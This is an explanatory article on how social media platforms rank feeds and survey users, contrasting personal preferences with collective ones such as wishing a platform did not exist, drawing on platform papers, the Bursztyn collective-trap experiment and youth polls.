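# Measuring collective preferences about online platforms

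## What a collective preference about a platform is

A collective preference about an online platform is a preference about what the platform, or something on it, should be for everyone. A personal preference is about what someone wants from the platform for themselves. One person can hold both. For example, someone may enjoy a video but think the site should not spread it, or open an app every day but wish that nobody had it.

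Social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, and the typical user spent more than two hours a day on it, according to figures cited in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Platform companies keep detailed records of what each user clicks on and watches. It is harder to find out what users want for everyone, because their behavior on the site barely shows it. That preference also concerns people who never use the site. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts non-users among a platform's stakeholders, the people its design affects, and lists surveys, interviews and structured deliberation among the ways to learn what stakeholders think.

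### How platforms rank a feed

A feed is the list of posts that a user scrolls through, and a recommender system is the software that chooses and orders them. On the large platforms, this system usually works in three steps, described in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). First, a fast method gathers candidate posts. A slower, more accurate model then scores them for the user. Finally, the system rearranges the list to meet other aims, such as keeping one author from filling the screen.

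For Instagram's Explore page, where people go to discover something new, several sources each pick hundreds of items out of billions, a light model sorts the resulting thousands, and a heavy model scores the best 100 (Meta, 2023). The main Instagram feed starts from a smaller pool, the accounts that the user already follows. There the light model keeps about 700 posts and the system gives about 500 of them a final score, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* page (updated June 2026).

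The scores are based mostly on engagement signals, which are recorded actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and seconds of watch time, that a platform uses to rank content. For each candidate post, the model estimates how likely the user is to take each action. Instagram predicts, among other things, how long the user will spend on the post, whether they will send it in a direct message, and whether they will turn the sound on. It also predicts how likely the user is to enjoy the post, but it infers enjoyment from likes, comments, reshares and viewing time.

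A ranking formula turns these predictions into a single number. Meta gave its general form for Explore:

Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(click) − w₃ × P(see less) + further terms

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and w₁ is the weight the company attaches to a like. The other terms work the same way, with a minus sign when the action is a request to see less of something. The posts with the highest totals go to the top. X (2026) gives a formula of the same form in the notes to its published code. It lists fifteen predicted actions, from reposting to expanding a photo, and puts negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting.

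Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads the code that X released in early December 2026 as giving a like a weight of 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Suppose the model predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like post A and a 0.1 percent chance that they will tap "not interested." On these two terms alone, post A scores 0.0708 − 0.0557, or about 0.015. If the chances for post B are 5 percent and 0.02 percent, it scores 0.0354 − 0.0111, or about 0.024, and ranks above post A. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, explains that each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, so one annoyed user does not cancel dozens of likes from other people. The negative weight is large because rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all.

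The probabilities are estimates that can be tested against later behaviour, while the weights are decisions about what the feed is for. Companies often revise the weights. According to Mick's record, X changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps that each increased the penalty.

The ranking formulas platforms use are also longer than the published outlines. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes the core of these formulas as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some of those terms score a post's quality regardless of who sees it, and on some platforms others predict how the user would answer a survey about the post. Engagement still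 dominates for a commercial reason. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. The ordinary feed in that comparison included many terms besides engagement, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to engagement ranking.

### Personal and collective questions

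Surveys can give a platform's operators information that its records don't contain. Survey questions about platforms vary in their object, which may be a single post, a rule or feature, or the platform itself. They also vary in their reference group, the people on whose behalf the respondent is answering. A personal question is about what respondents want or get for themselves, while a collective question is about what they want a post, rule or platform to be for everyone.

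| Object | Personal question | Collective question |
|---|---|---|
| A post | Is this post worth your time? | Is this post good or bad for the world? |
| A rule or feature | Would you switch off autoplay in your own app? | Should autoplay be off for everyone? |
| The platform | How much would someone have to pay you to give up the app for four weeks? | Would you prefer to live in a world without the app? |

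The autoplay questions are made up, but the others have close counterparts in real surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a post was worth their time, and that Facebook has asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students both kinds of question about the platform. In a counterfactual-world question, such as the one about a world without the app, people compare the present world with one where the platform, or their community's use of it, is absent or different.

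The usual ways of sorting user feedback don't distinguish questions by reference group. Cunningham and colleagues sort surveys by object, separating those about a specific item from those about the platform as a whole. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on four scales: impulsive to deliberative, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated, and ambiguous to clear. "Is this worth your time?" and "Is this good for the world?" would score about the same on all four, though people may well answer yes to one and no to the other.

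Ruth, a hypothetical user, sees a video of two strangers shouting at each other in a supermarket. She enjoys it, watches it again and sends it to her sister. If a survey asked whether it was worth her time, she would say no, because she had meant to be asleep by then. She also thinks the video is bad for the world, because someone filmed the pair without asking and half a million people are now laughing at them. She would rather the app did not exist, but her friends use it to plan their weekends, so she would miss out if she left on her own.

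Ruth's reactions are consistent with each other. Her enjoyment and her regret are both about what the video did for her. When she calls it bad for the world, she is judging the video's effect on everyone, including the two people in it. Her wish about the app also concerns everyone, but it is about the whole platform.

Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This distinction explains Ruth's regret about the late night, but it doesn't by itself explain her view of what the video does to others. Even if she were well rested and had perfect self-control, she might decide that the video was worth forty seconds of her evening and still want the site to stop spreading it.

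A collective question is about a change for everyone, but respondents can give the same answer for different reasons. Ruth might want the app gone because she thinks it harms teenagers, or because her own weekends would be easier to arrange. The word "everyone" also needs defining, since it can mean the students on one campus, all the users of an app, or the public, including people who have never opened it.

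### What a record of clicks leaves out

Engagement is an imperfect record even of personal values. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere surveyed 715 users of X about their values and compared their feed of followed accounts with the feed the algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People reply to things that anger them, and the system counts those replies as interest. Better measurement of behaviour might correct some of this, since bookmarks, long comments and "not interested" taps all indicate something about what a person wants from their own feed.

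The app gives Ruth no action that expresses her view that the video is bad for the world. Lazar and colleagues write that societal values "rarely manifest as discrete choices that a recommender can observe." Muting, hiding and unfollowing change only what Ruth sees. If she taps "not interested", the platform cannot tell whether she objects to the video or is bored by it. The formula uses the tap to predict what she would dislike, but her complaint is that other people are watching. Reporting comes closest, since a report can lead to a post's removal. But Instagram invites reports of posts that break its rules or that users think are spam or false news, and a video of a supermarket quarrel may be none of these. Meanwhile, her two viewings and her message to her sister count in the video's favour.

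Her wish that the app did not exist is even further from anything the log records. It is an example of a collective trap, which *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes as a situation in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it. Each person stays because they would be worse off if they left while others stayed, even if they would be better off had the product never existed.

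Three situations matter to someone in a trap: everybody uses the app, everybody else uses it, or nobody does. Ruth would most like nobody to use it and would least like to be the only one left out. An enthusiast would most like everybody to use it. Both would rather use the app along with everybody else than be left out, and staying on the app can reveal only that preference, because neither can choose a world where nobody has it. Their usage records could be identical. More data about their behaviour would not distinguish them, though one survey question might. People without an account leave no engagement signals, even where other people's use of the app makes their lives worse.

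Once a platform has asked some users, it can look for patterns that link their answers to their behaviour and use them to predict what others would say. These predictions depend on the initial answers, and there is no agreement about whom to ask, what to ask them, or how much weight to give their answers.

### Five views on which answers should count

One view is that platforms should ask users about their own experience, because people are the best judges of what a post did for them. Others would ask users about the effect on everyone, such as whether a post is good for the world or whether the platform should exist. Some would let all users vote on the platform's rules, to give them power as well as a voice. Supporters of deliberation would convene a smaller panel that resembles the wider public and studies the issue before giving its judgement. Others would let each person choose for themselves.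 DiResta and Kramer (2026) suggest this in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, where they present MySky, a feed that users of the social network Bluesky can adjust, and ask why companies should decide how people experience these apps.

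## Asking users about their own experience

Most large platforms that use surveys in ranking act on the first of these views. They ask some users about a post those users have just seen, predict what everyone else would have answered, and use the prediction to order the feed.

Platforms have reason to ask users about their own experience because engagement is ambiguous. Someone may watch a video to the end because it is good, or because the title promised an ending that never came. The viewer knows which it was, and a platform can easily find out with a one-line question. It can act on the answers without settling any dispute about what is good for society, because each person's answers mainly shape that person's own feed. If people don't value hoaxes, bait and quarrels for themselves, feeds built on their answers will contain fewer of them, which is much of what people would have requested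 if asked about the platform as a whole.

YouTube began surveying viewers because clicks and watch time did not reliably measure what they valued. In 2011, its engineers noticed that people were clicking on videos that did not contain what the title promised. They began counting watch time as well in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, as it explained in a 2021 post on its recommendation system. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars.

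Facebook was surveying tens of thousands of people a day by 2015. One survey showed people two posts and asked which they would rather see. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul) gives the example of hoaxes, which attracted many comments and reshares although people said they would rather see something else. If enough respondents preferred other posts to a viral one, Facebook moved the viral post down. In 2019 the company began asking which posts were worth people's time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) reports that Facebook used the answers to rank links from May and photos and videos from August.

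Some evidence suggests that personal questions have wider benefits. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, even though the question does not mention truth or other people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that users of Twitter, now X, did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement algorithm selected for them. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it may also have given people more posts they already agreed with.

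### What platforms knew in 2024

The image-sharing site Pinterest has promoted this approach more openly than most platforms. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, it uses in-app surveys and independent assessments of quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the surveys as a way to rank content for qualities such as inspiration and relevance. Pinterest employees also helped write the 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which is still the broadest account of how companies use such signals.

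Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind that review already surveyed users about individual posts. Participants had learned that wording matters a great deal. On a five-point scale, most people choose four or five, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube once addressed this with a scale of mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding."

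The review contains less evidence on whether surveys help a platform keep its users, which companies call retention and measure by whether people continue to visit. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of a link. Engineers at TikTok, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have since published results from live systems.

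### How an answer reaches the feed

These systems combine a survey, a model that predicts the answers, a way for the predictions to affect the ranking, and an experiment to see what changes. A collective question would need all four parts.

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS), which runs on Facebook Reels, the company's short-video feed. Every day the system picks a random share of viewing sessions and displays one question, which viewers answer on a scale from one to five: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Random selection is an advantage over likes and "not interested" taps, because a small minority of users produces most of those and some people use them to push a post up or down for others. Users can't volunteer for a random survey, but they can ignore it, so Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse.

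Designers also have to decide when to ask the question. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that people have seen enough to judge. This rule leaves out most people who swipe away at once, who may be the least satisfied. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, avoided this problem by surveying people about skipped videos too.

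Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 percent of those displays, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

A survey prediction model is trained on the few users who answer, and it predicts how every user would answer about every post. Meta built its UTIS model as a small layer on top of the main ranking model. The layer takes the main model's engagement predictions, along with other facts about the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations go with high ratings. To simplify the task, the engineers first reduced the five-point answers to two categories.

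Before this, Facebook had inferred interests from rules of thumb about behavior. When those rules labelled a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. The UTIS model raised this share, known as precision, to 63.2 percent. It also identified 66.1 percent of the videos that did match people's interests, up from 45.4 percent under the old rules.

Other platforms have found prediction just as hard. One company at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain roughly 4 percent of the variation. Several companies said that a model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data so that it can compare its predictions with them. Even weak predictions can be useful when they help rank hundreds of candidate videos,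 many times a day, for millions of people.

Because these models rely heavily on engagement predictions, the survey score is partly a reweighting of those predictions, with weights based on the survey answers. This could be a problem for collective questions, because a model can predict what Ruth would call good for the world only if something in her behavior or in the video correlates with that judgment.

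The simplest way to use the prediction is to add it to the ranking formula. TikTok's version appears in Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*:

Final score = w₁ × P(survey answer 1) + w₂ × P(survey answer 2) + further survey terms + other scores

A survey answer here might be "I don't like it," and the other scores cover likes, follows and the rest.

Bakhshi and colleagues acted more cautiously, changing a video's score only when the model was fairly confident. If the predicted probability of a favorable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it falls. Videos in between keep their scores. If the boost is 0.02 and the penalty rate is 0.1, for example, a video with a probability of 0.80 gains 0.02, one with 0.28 loses 0.01, and one with 0.08 loses 0.03. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80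 percent of boosted videos would deserve the boost. For demotions, they aimed for 60 percent.

Kuaishou's engineers train the ranking model itself on survey answers instead of adding a survey term to the formula. They show the model pairs of videos and train it to rank the one with the better survey answer higher. In ordinary training, the much larger amount of behavioral data would outweigh the few survey answers, so a separate set of parameters learns from the answers alone and then pulls the main model toward them. The company still decides how much the survey counts, through weights in the training process.

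The last part is an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new ranking while a comparison group keeps the old one. Meta tested the UTIS model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and violations of the company's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. The change in ratings is the least surprising result, since the new ranking favored videos that the model predicted people would rate highly. The rise in engagement is better evidence for the personal view, because it suggests that a platform can ask people what they want without losing their attention.

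The other companies reported smaller changes in the same direction. In a seven-day test in two parts of Kuaishou's service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and seven-day retention rose by about 0.04 percent. In *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), correcting for bias in the satisfaction data further increased retention and watch time over another seven days. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent, according to Yu and colleagues.

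These results resolve much of the doubt that remained in 2024. Satisfaction, engagement and retention can all rise while complaints fall, at least over a week or two. The companies ran and reported the tests themselves and have little reason to publish a survey model that failed, but similar results from three competitors are still hard to dismiss.

### A question about coming back

Meta's researchers then tested which personal question best predicts whether someone will return. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put three questions to separate samples of users in 18 countries. They checked whether adding a person's survey answer to a model improved its prediction of whether that person would return the next day.

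| Question | Answers collected | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | – | 78.0% |
| "How likely or unlikely are you to return … to view more posts like this?" | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% |

The first of these questions, which Bakhshi and colleagues call Retentive Relevance, was the only one that improved the predictions by a statistically significant amount. The model already had four weeks of each user's history and their activity that day, so a gain of five percentage points from one answer about one video is large. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent.

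The questions do overlap. Within the same kind of content, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with the interest question. Intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" for videos about learning or home repair, and with interest for videos about celebrities and fashion.

But the survey question that best predicts whether users return is the one about returning. Asking whether a video was worth their time did not improve the forecast, even though that question is closer to what most people would mean by value. A platform that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return will ask less about whether its videos are good and more about whether people will be back.

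The interest question's failure here is compatible with Meta's result, which credits the UTIS model, built on the same question, with better retention. Here, a single answer did not help to forecast what a particular person would do the next day. Meta's result concerns the average effect of ranking millions of feeds by predicted answers.

Meta's researchers also ranked videos by predicted answers to the return question, in a 14-day test. Sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the like rate rose by 0.169. Complaints fell by much more than visits rose, with reports of content down 1.36 and "not interested" taps down 2.6. The paper labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and as percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage makes sense for it, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000. Bakhshi and colleagues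 acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test do not show longer-term value to users.

### What a retention test filters out

Suppose a team drafts ten survey questions, builds a model to predict the answers to each, and tries each model's score in the ranking. If the team keeps the scores that raise retention and drops those that lower it, the remaining questions will be ones whose answers favor more visits. They may be good questions, and people may answer them honestly. But the team would have dropped a question that revealed a wish for everyone to visit less, so its absence from the results doesn't show how common that wish is.

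Platforms judge surveys partly by how they relate to retention and usage. Meta reports that every deployed use of the UTIS model improved retention, one of its top-tier metrics. TikTok's engineers support their satisfaction survey by noting that the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with the number of daily users. Companies at the 2024 workshop also looked for wordings that matched their existing measures of quality. No company in this literature describes keeping a survey score because it led people to use the app less.

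Ruth, who wishes the app did not exist, could truthfully say that she is very likely to return, because her friends make their weekend plans there. Someone enthusiastic about the app would give the same answer. Asking whether a video matches her interests doesn't distinguish them either, since Ruth could say yes and still want the app gone. Both questions are about a situation in which the app exists and her friends use it.

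Like a survey about users' own experience, an A/B test can't show whether users would be happier if their friends also spent less time on the app, however long it runs. The test changes the feed for some users while most of their friends keep the old one. If the new feed led one user to spend less time on the app, she would miss more of the plans her friends were still making there, and that loss would count against the new feed in the results.

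A survey's effect depends on how the company combines the answers as well as on how it words the question. TikTok has a second survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform, and people who object can choose a reason, such as that it is hateful or sexually suggestive. This is close to a collective question, but the model predicts whether each viewer would object and ranks the video lower for those who probably would. People who think the video should not be on TikTok therefore see less of it, while those who don't mind may see it as often as before. Facebook's 2015 rule instead combined many people's answers to a personal question into a verdict on a viral post, and then moved that post down for others as well.

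YouTube does not rely on personal satisfaction alone. In its 2021 post, the company wrote that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, human evaluators assess videos against written guidelines, and their assessments can overrule clicks, watch time and surveys. YouTube also reports that only a very small portion of the viewers it surveyed found such content satisfying, so survey answers would usually have counted against recommending it too, and the evaluators are there for the exceptions.

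Defenders of personal questions can reply that a signal helps users only if the company keeps using it. A ranking term that reduces visits needs an executive to protect it whenever revenue disappoints, and the next executive may not, whereas a term that brings people back needs no protection because it supports revenue. The companies' longer experiments also suggest that retention is a better guide than its critics assume. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active, according to evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had more than recovered by three months. A company that waits for such results will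 find commercial reasons to cut clickbait.

This is a strong argument for using personal questions to decide what people see once they have opened the app. It is also a reason to run the tests for much longer than one or two weeks, since the early results at both Facebook and YouTube were the opposite of the later ones. But it gives platforms no reason to act on answers that conflict with retention at every time scale, such as a wish for everyone to use the app less. Some businesses do ask about outcomes outside their apps. The dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went, even though a very good date may lead both people to stop using it. The closest equivalent for a social platform would be to ask people how their lives would go without it.

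## Asking whether people want the platform to exist

Asking people how their lives would go without a platform is harder than it sounds, because "without it" can mean either that they lose the platform while their friends keep it or that nobody has it.

### One user, two honest answers

Suppose Ruth's well-being is 0 when nobody uses the app, −2 when everyone uses it, and −5 when she quits and everyone else stays.

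A personal question takes other people's behavior as given. If a survey asks Ruth what the app is worth to her, she compares using it (−2) with being left out (−5) and answers +3. If it asks whether she would prefer a world without the app, she compares using it (−2) with the app not existing (0) and says yes, because the app's existence is worth −2 to her. Both answers are honest, and they differ because the questions use different baselines.

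| | Everyone uses the app | Only this person quits | Nobody uses it | Personal answer | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −2 | −5 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| An enthusiast | +2 | −1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |

Only the counterfactual question separates Ruth from the enthusiast.

Ruth's two answers are 5 points apart, which is what she would lose by being left out. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, most economic studies of products like this one assume that people who don't use the product lose nothing when others do. Under that assumption, people would always give the same answer to both questions, as they would for a toaster, and a collective trap would be impossible.

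A personal answer can even rise because a company has made life worse for people who stay off its platform. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Suppose a change like this lowers Ruth's well-being from −5 to −6 if she quits alone. Her personal answer rises from 3 to 4, and the company could present this as proof that she values the app more. But she is no better off, and her counterfactual answer is still −2.

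### Putting a price on both answers

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues put both kinds of question to American college students, with money at stake. Their final samples contained 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of maps apps such as Google Maps, along with some students who didn't use the two social platforms. Each user answered three questions about a four-week break:

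- How much money would you need to deactivate your account while other students keep theirs?
- How much would you need if the researchers were also asking all the other participating students at your university to deactivate?
- Would you want all participating students, including you, to deactivate, and how much is that outcome worth to you?

The gap between the first two amounts shows how much of the app's value depends on other students using it. The last question asks about the counterfactual.

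The researchers used a standard method to encourage honest answers. Suppose a student needs at least $50 to give up TikTok for four weeks. She makes a series of choices, such as keeping her account or taking $100 to deactivate it, until her answers narrow her price to a $20 range. A computer separately generates an offer. If she is the student selected for the study and the offer exceeds her price, she deactivates and receives the full offer. Otherwise she keeps her account. She can't raise the payment by exaggerating. If she holds out for $90, she could miss a $70 offer that she would have been glad to take.

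For the counterfactual question, the researchers said they would pick one student at random to decide for everyone taking part at that university. The other students would receive just enough money to make up for deactivating. The decider first chose, without payment, whether everyone would deactivate or stay. She then saw offers of money to accept the outcome she had turned down. If she wanted everyone to deactivate and refused $40 to leave things as they were, the deactivation was worth at least $40 to her. If she went back to the app early, the deactivation would end for everyone and she would lose any payment, so she couldn't keep using the app while her classmates were off it.

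The group pause would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. They didn't reach that share anywhere, so no group pause took place. Reaching it was always unlikely, since the recruiting company's panel covered about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which suggested that the pause was likely, may have come close to deception. They saw no other practical way to give the question real stakes.

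| | TikTok users | Instagram users | Maps users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Average payment needed when other students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average value of the app staying available to all | −$24 | −$6 | +$17 |
| Share who chose to have everyone quit | 60% | 46% | about 27% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app (unpaid question) | 33% | 57% | 5% |

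The TikTok and Instagram figures come from the article published in December 2025. The November 2023 working paper reported slightly stronger results. In it, the average value of keeping the app available to everyone was −$28 for TikTok and −$10 for Instagram, and the shares who wanted everyone to quit were 64 percent for TikTok and 48 percent for Instagram. TikTok users needed a payment of $59 to quit alone. In both versions, students wanted a substantial payment to leave TikTok by themselves, yet on average they would have paid to have everyone leave together.

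The result is much more certain for TikTok than for Instagram. Based on the spread of answers and the number of users, the Instagram average of −$6 has a margin of error of about $14, so the true average could be positive or negative. Fewer than half of Instagram users wanted everyone to quit.

Many students also had only a mild preference. The median TikTok user chose the group pause but wouldn't have given up $20 for it. The median Instagram user wanted the app to stay but would have accepted less than $20 to see everyone leave. The averages combine these near-indifferent students with some who valued the platform's presence at more than $200 and others who valued its absence at more than $200.

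Students who didn't use the platforms, a group that most in-app surveys miss, were more negative. They would have given up an average of $65 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram, though the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users.

### Why students stay

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. They coded the answers of 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok as fear of missing out. On TikTok, a third mentioned addiction and almost as many mentioned entertainment.

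This supports the idea of a trap, but answers to another question complicate it. The researchers asked students how they would feel if they alone deactivated. Among Instagram users who wanted a world without the platform, 38 percent expressed a fear of missing out, 35 percent said they would be indifferent, and 18 percent mentioned a benefit. Among those who wanted Instagram to exist, 41 percent expressed a fear of missing out. The fear is about equally common in both groups, so researchers can't use it to identify who is trapped.

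Even when others were asked to quit too, TikTok users wanted $39 on average to stay off the app. They would have liked everyone to leave, but many would have wanted to go back once their classmates had gone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few with access, or may use the app for news and prefer it with fewer classmates around. An agreement to quit together could therefore fail without enforcement, and saying that one prefers a world without the app is poor evidence that one would keep to a voluntary pact.

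### The comparison with maps apps

Students might want less technology of any kind, or resent large technology companies, without being caught in a trap. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned students in the second wave to answer about either Instagram or maps apps. Few people feel excluded because their friends use Google Maps, so maps should get a positive value on the counterfactual question, and they did ($17).

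But the value of maps also fell between the personal and counterfactual questions, from $49 to $17. That drop is about three-fifths the size of Instagram's $53 drop, even though maps put little social pressure on anyone. The paper's estimates imply that roughly a quarter of maps users chose to have everyone deactivate their maps for four weeks.

The survey's design may explain part of this drop. Students could name a price between $0 and $200 for quitting alone, but between −$200 and $200 for the group pause. Careless answers would pull the average toward $100 on the first scale and toward $0 on the second. Bursztyn and colleagues checked one version of this problem by assigning −$210 to everyone who needed no payment to quit alone. The personal values were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also found little sign that the opening offer influenced the prices students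 gave for quitting alone.

If the whole $32 drop for maps reflected general dislike of technology or quirks of the method, removing it would turn Instagram's −$6 into about +$26, and TikTok's −$24 into about +$8. That correction is probably too large, because a student who wishes her classmates would look at their phones less has a real preference, even if it has little to do with missing out. Still, the comparison leaves some doubt about whether the average student was worse off because these platforms existed. It gives stronger support to the claim that students saw much less collective value in Instagram than in maps.

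The students who took part were also not typical users. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join a study that might require them to deactivate, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. About 70 percent of the users in the final samples were women.

### Paid and unpaid answers

After this experiment, students answered an unpaid question about whether they would prefer to live in a world with or without the platform. A platform or a polling company could easily repeat that question every year, though it could not repeat the experiment that often.

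Within each platform, the two kinds of answer agree well. Students who said they would prefer a world without TikTok also put a much lower value on keeping it at their university, and the same was true for Instagram. The unpaid question can therefore help identify who wants a platform gone.

The percentages agree less well. Among TikTok users, 60 percent chose the group pause in the paid choice, but only 33 percent said in the unpaid question that they preferred a world without the app. Among Instagram users, the shares were 46 percent paid and 57 percent unpaid. The paid choices suggest that users are more eager to be rid of TikTok than Instagram, while the unpaid answers suggest the reverse.

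The questions describe different situations, which may explain some of this. The paid question is about a four-week break from TikTok at one university. Someone who enjoys the videos may welcome a month off but not want to lose them for good. For Instagram, students estimated that only 60 percent of their mutual friends on the app were fellow students. The rest could keep posting during a campus pause, so students might still miss out on their posts, which couldn't happen if Instagram didn't exist.

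Maps apps show the same difference. Only 5 percent of users would prefer a world without them, while about a quarter chose a four-week group pause. So most of those who chose the pause can't have wanted maps apps to disappear.

Answers to questions without stakes can also overstate what people would do. Another such question asked users to rank three outcomes: everyone deactivates, nobody does, or only they do. A third of TikTok users ranked deactivating alone first, which they could already do at any time. But when the offer was real, only 8 percent were willing to deactivate alone without payment. For Instagram, the shares were 29 and 14 percent. The real offer was limited to four weeks, so the questions don't match exactly, but the gap is large.

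A clear advantage of the unpaid question is that people will answer it without agreeing to deactivate anything. Among Instagram users who refused to join the study, 39 percent preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by their size gives about 47 percent, which is probably a better estimate for the Instagram users who began the survey.

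### "Never invented"

National pollsters have asked simpler versions of the question. In 2024, the Harris Poll asked 1,006 American adults aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Half said yes for X, 47 percent for TikTok, 43 percent for Snapchat, 37 percent for Facebook and 34 percent for Instagram. The share was 15 percent for YouTube and 17 percent for both Netflix and the internet.

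Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Will Johnson, chief executive of the polling firm, explained the reasoning in The Salt Lake Tribune's *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (2024). People can usually avoid products they dislike, so few people who use a hairbrush every day wish hairbrushes didn't exist. When many users of a product wish it didn't exist, something other than enjoyment may be keeping them on it. In the same poll, 52 percent said social media had benefited their own lives, and 60 percent said it had a negative effect on society.

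Haidt and Johnson compare these answers with those from a 2014 survey of smokers, more than 71 percent of whom regretted ever starting. This comparison mixes the two kinds of question. A smoker who regrets starting wishes she had acted differently, and she could feel that way even if nobody else had ever smoked. Addiction and a collective trap can both make someone resent a product she uses every day, so the "never invented" question can't distinguish between them.

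The Harris Poll asked 1,013 American parents a version of the question in February 2025. It told them to think about their child's experience growing up and say which products they wished "had never been invented." Sixty-three percent chose TikTok, 62 percent chose guns, and 9 percent chose bicycles. Few parents can have a serious grievance against bicycles, so the 9 percent roughly indicates how many people will agree with almost any item on such a list. The opening words about children also direct attention to possible harms, which may help explain why parents were more negative than young adults.

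### How small changes move the answer

A British poll shows how much the answers depend on wording. In 2025, BSI, the UK's national standards body, surveyed 1,293 people aged 16 to 21. BSI's *Half of young people want to grow up in a world without internet* (2025) takes its headline from the 47 percent who would rather be young in a world without the internet. The full report, *Supporting a safe and secure world for adolescents* (2025), adds that only 27 percent would rather social media did not exist.

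A world without the internet would have no social media either, so it is odd that far more people chose to lose the internet than to lose social media alone. Some may object to other parts of the internet. It seems likelier that "be young in a world without the internet" makes people think of a whole childhood, with more time outdoors and no phones at dinner, while "social media did not exist" makes them think of the apps they would lose. The 2024 American poll supports this reading, since only 17 percent of the young adults in it wished the internet had never been invented. However, they were older and lived in a different country.

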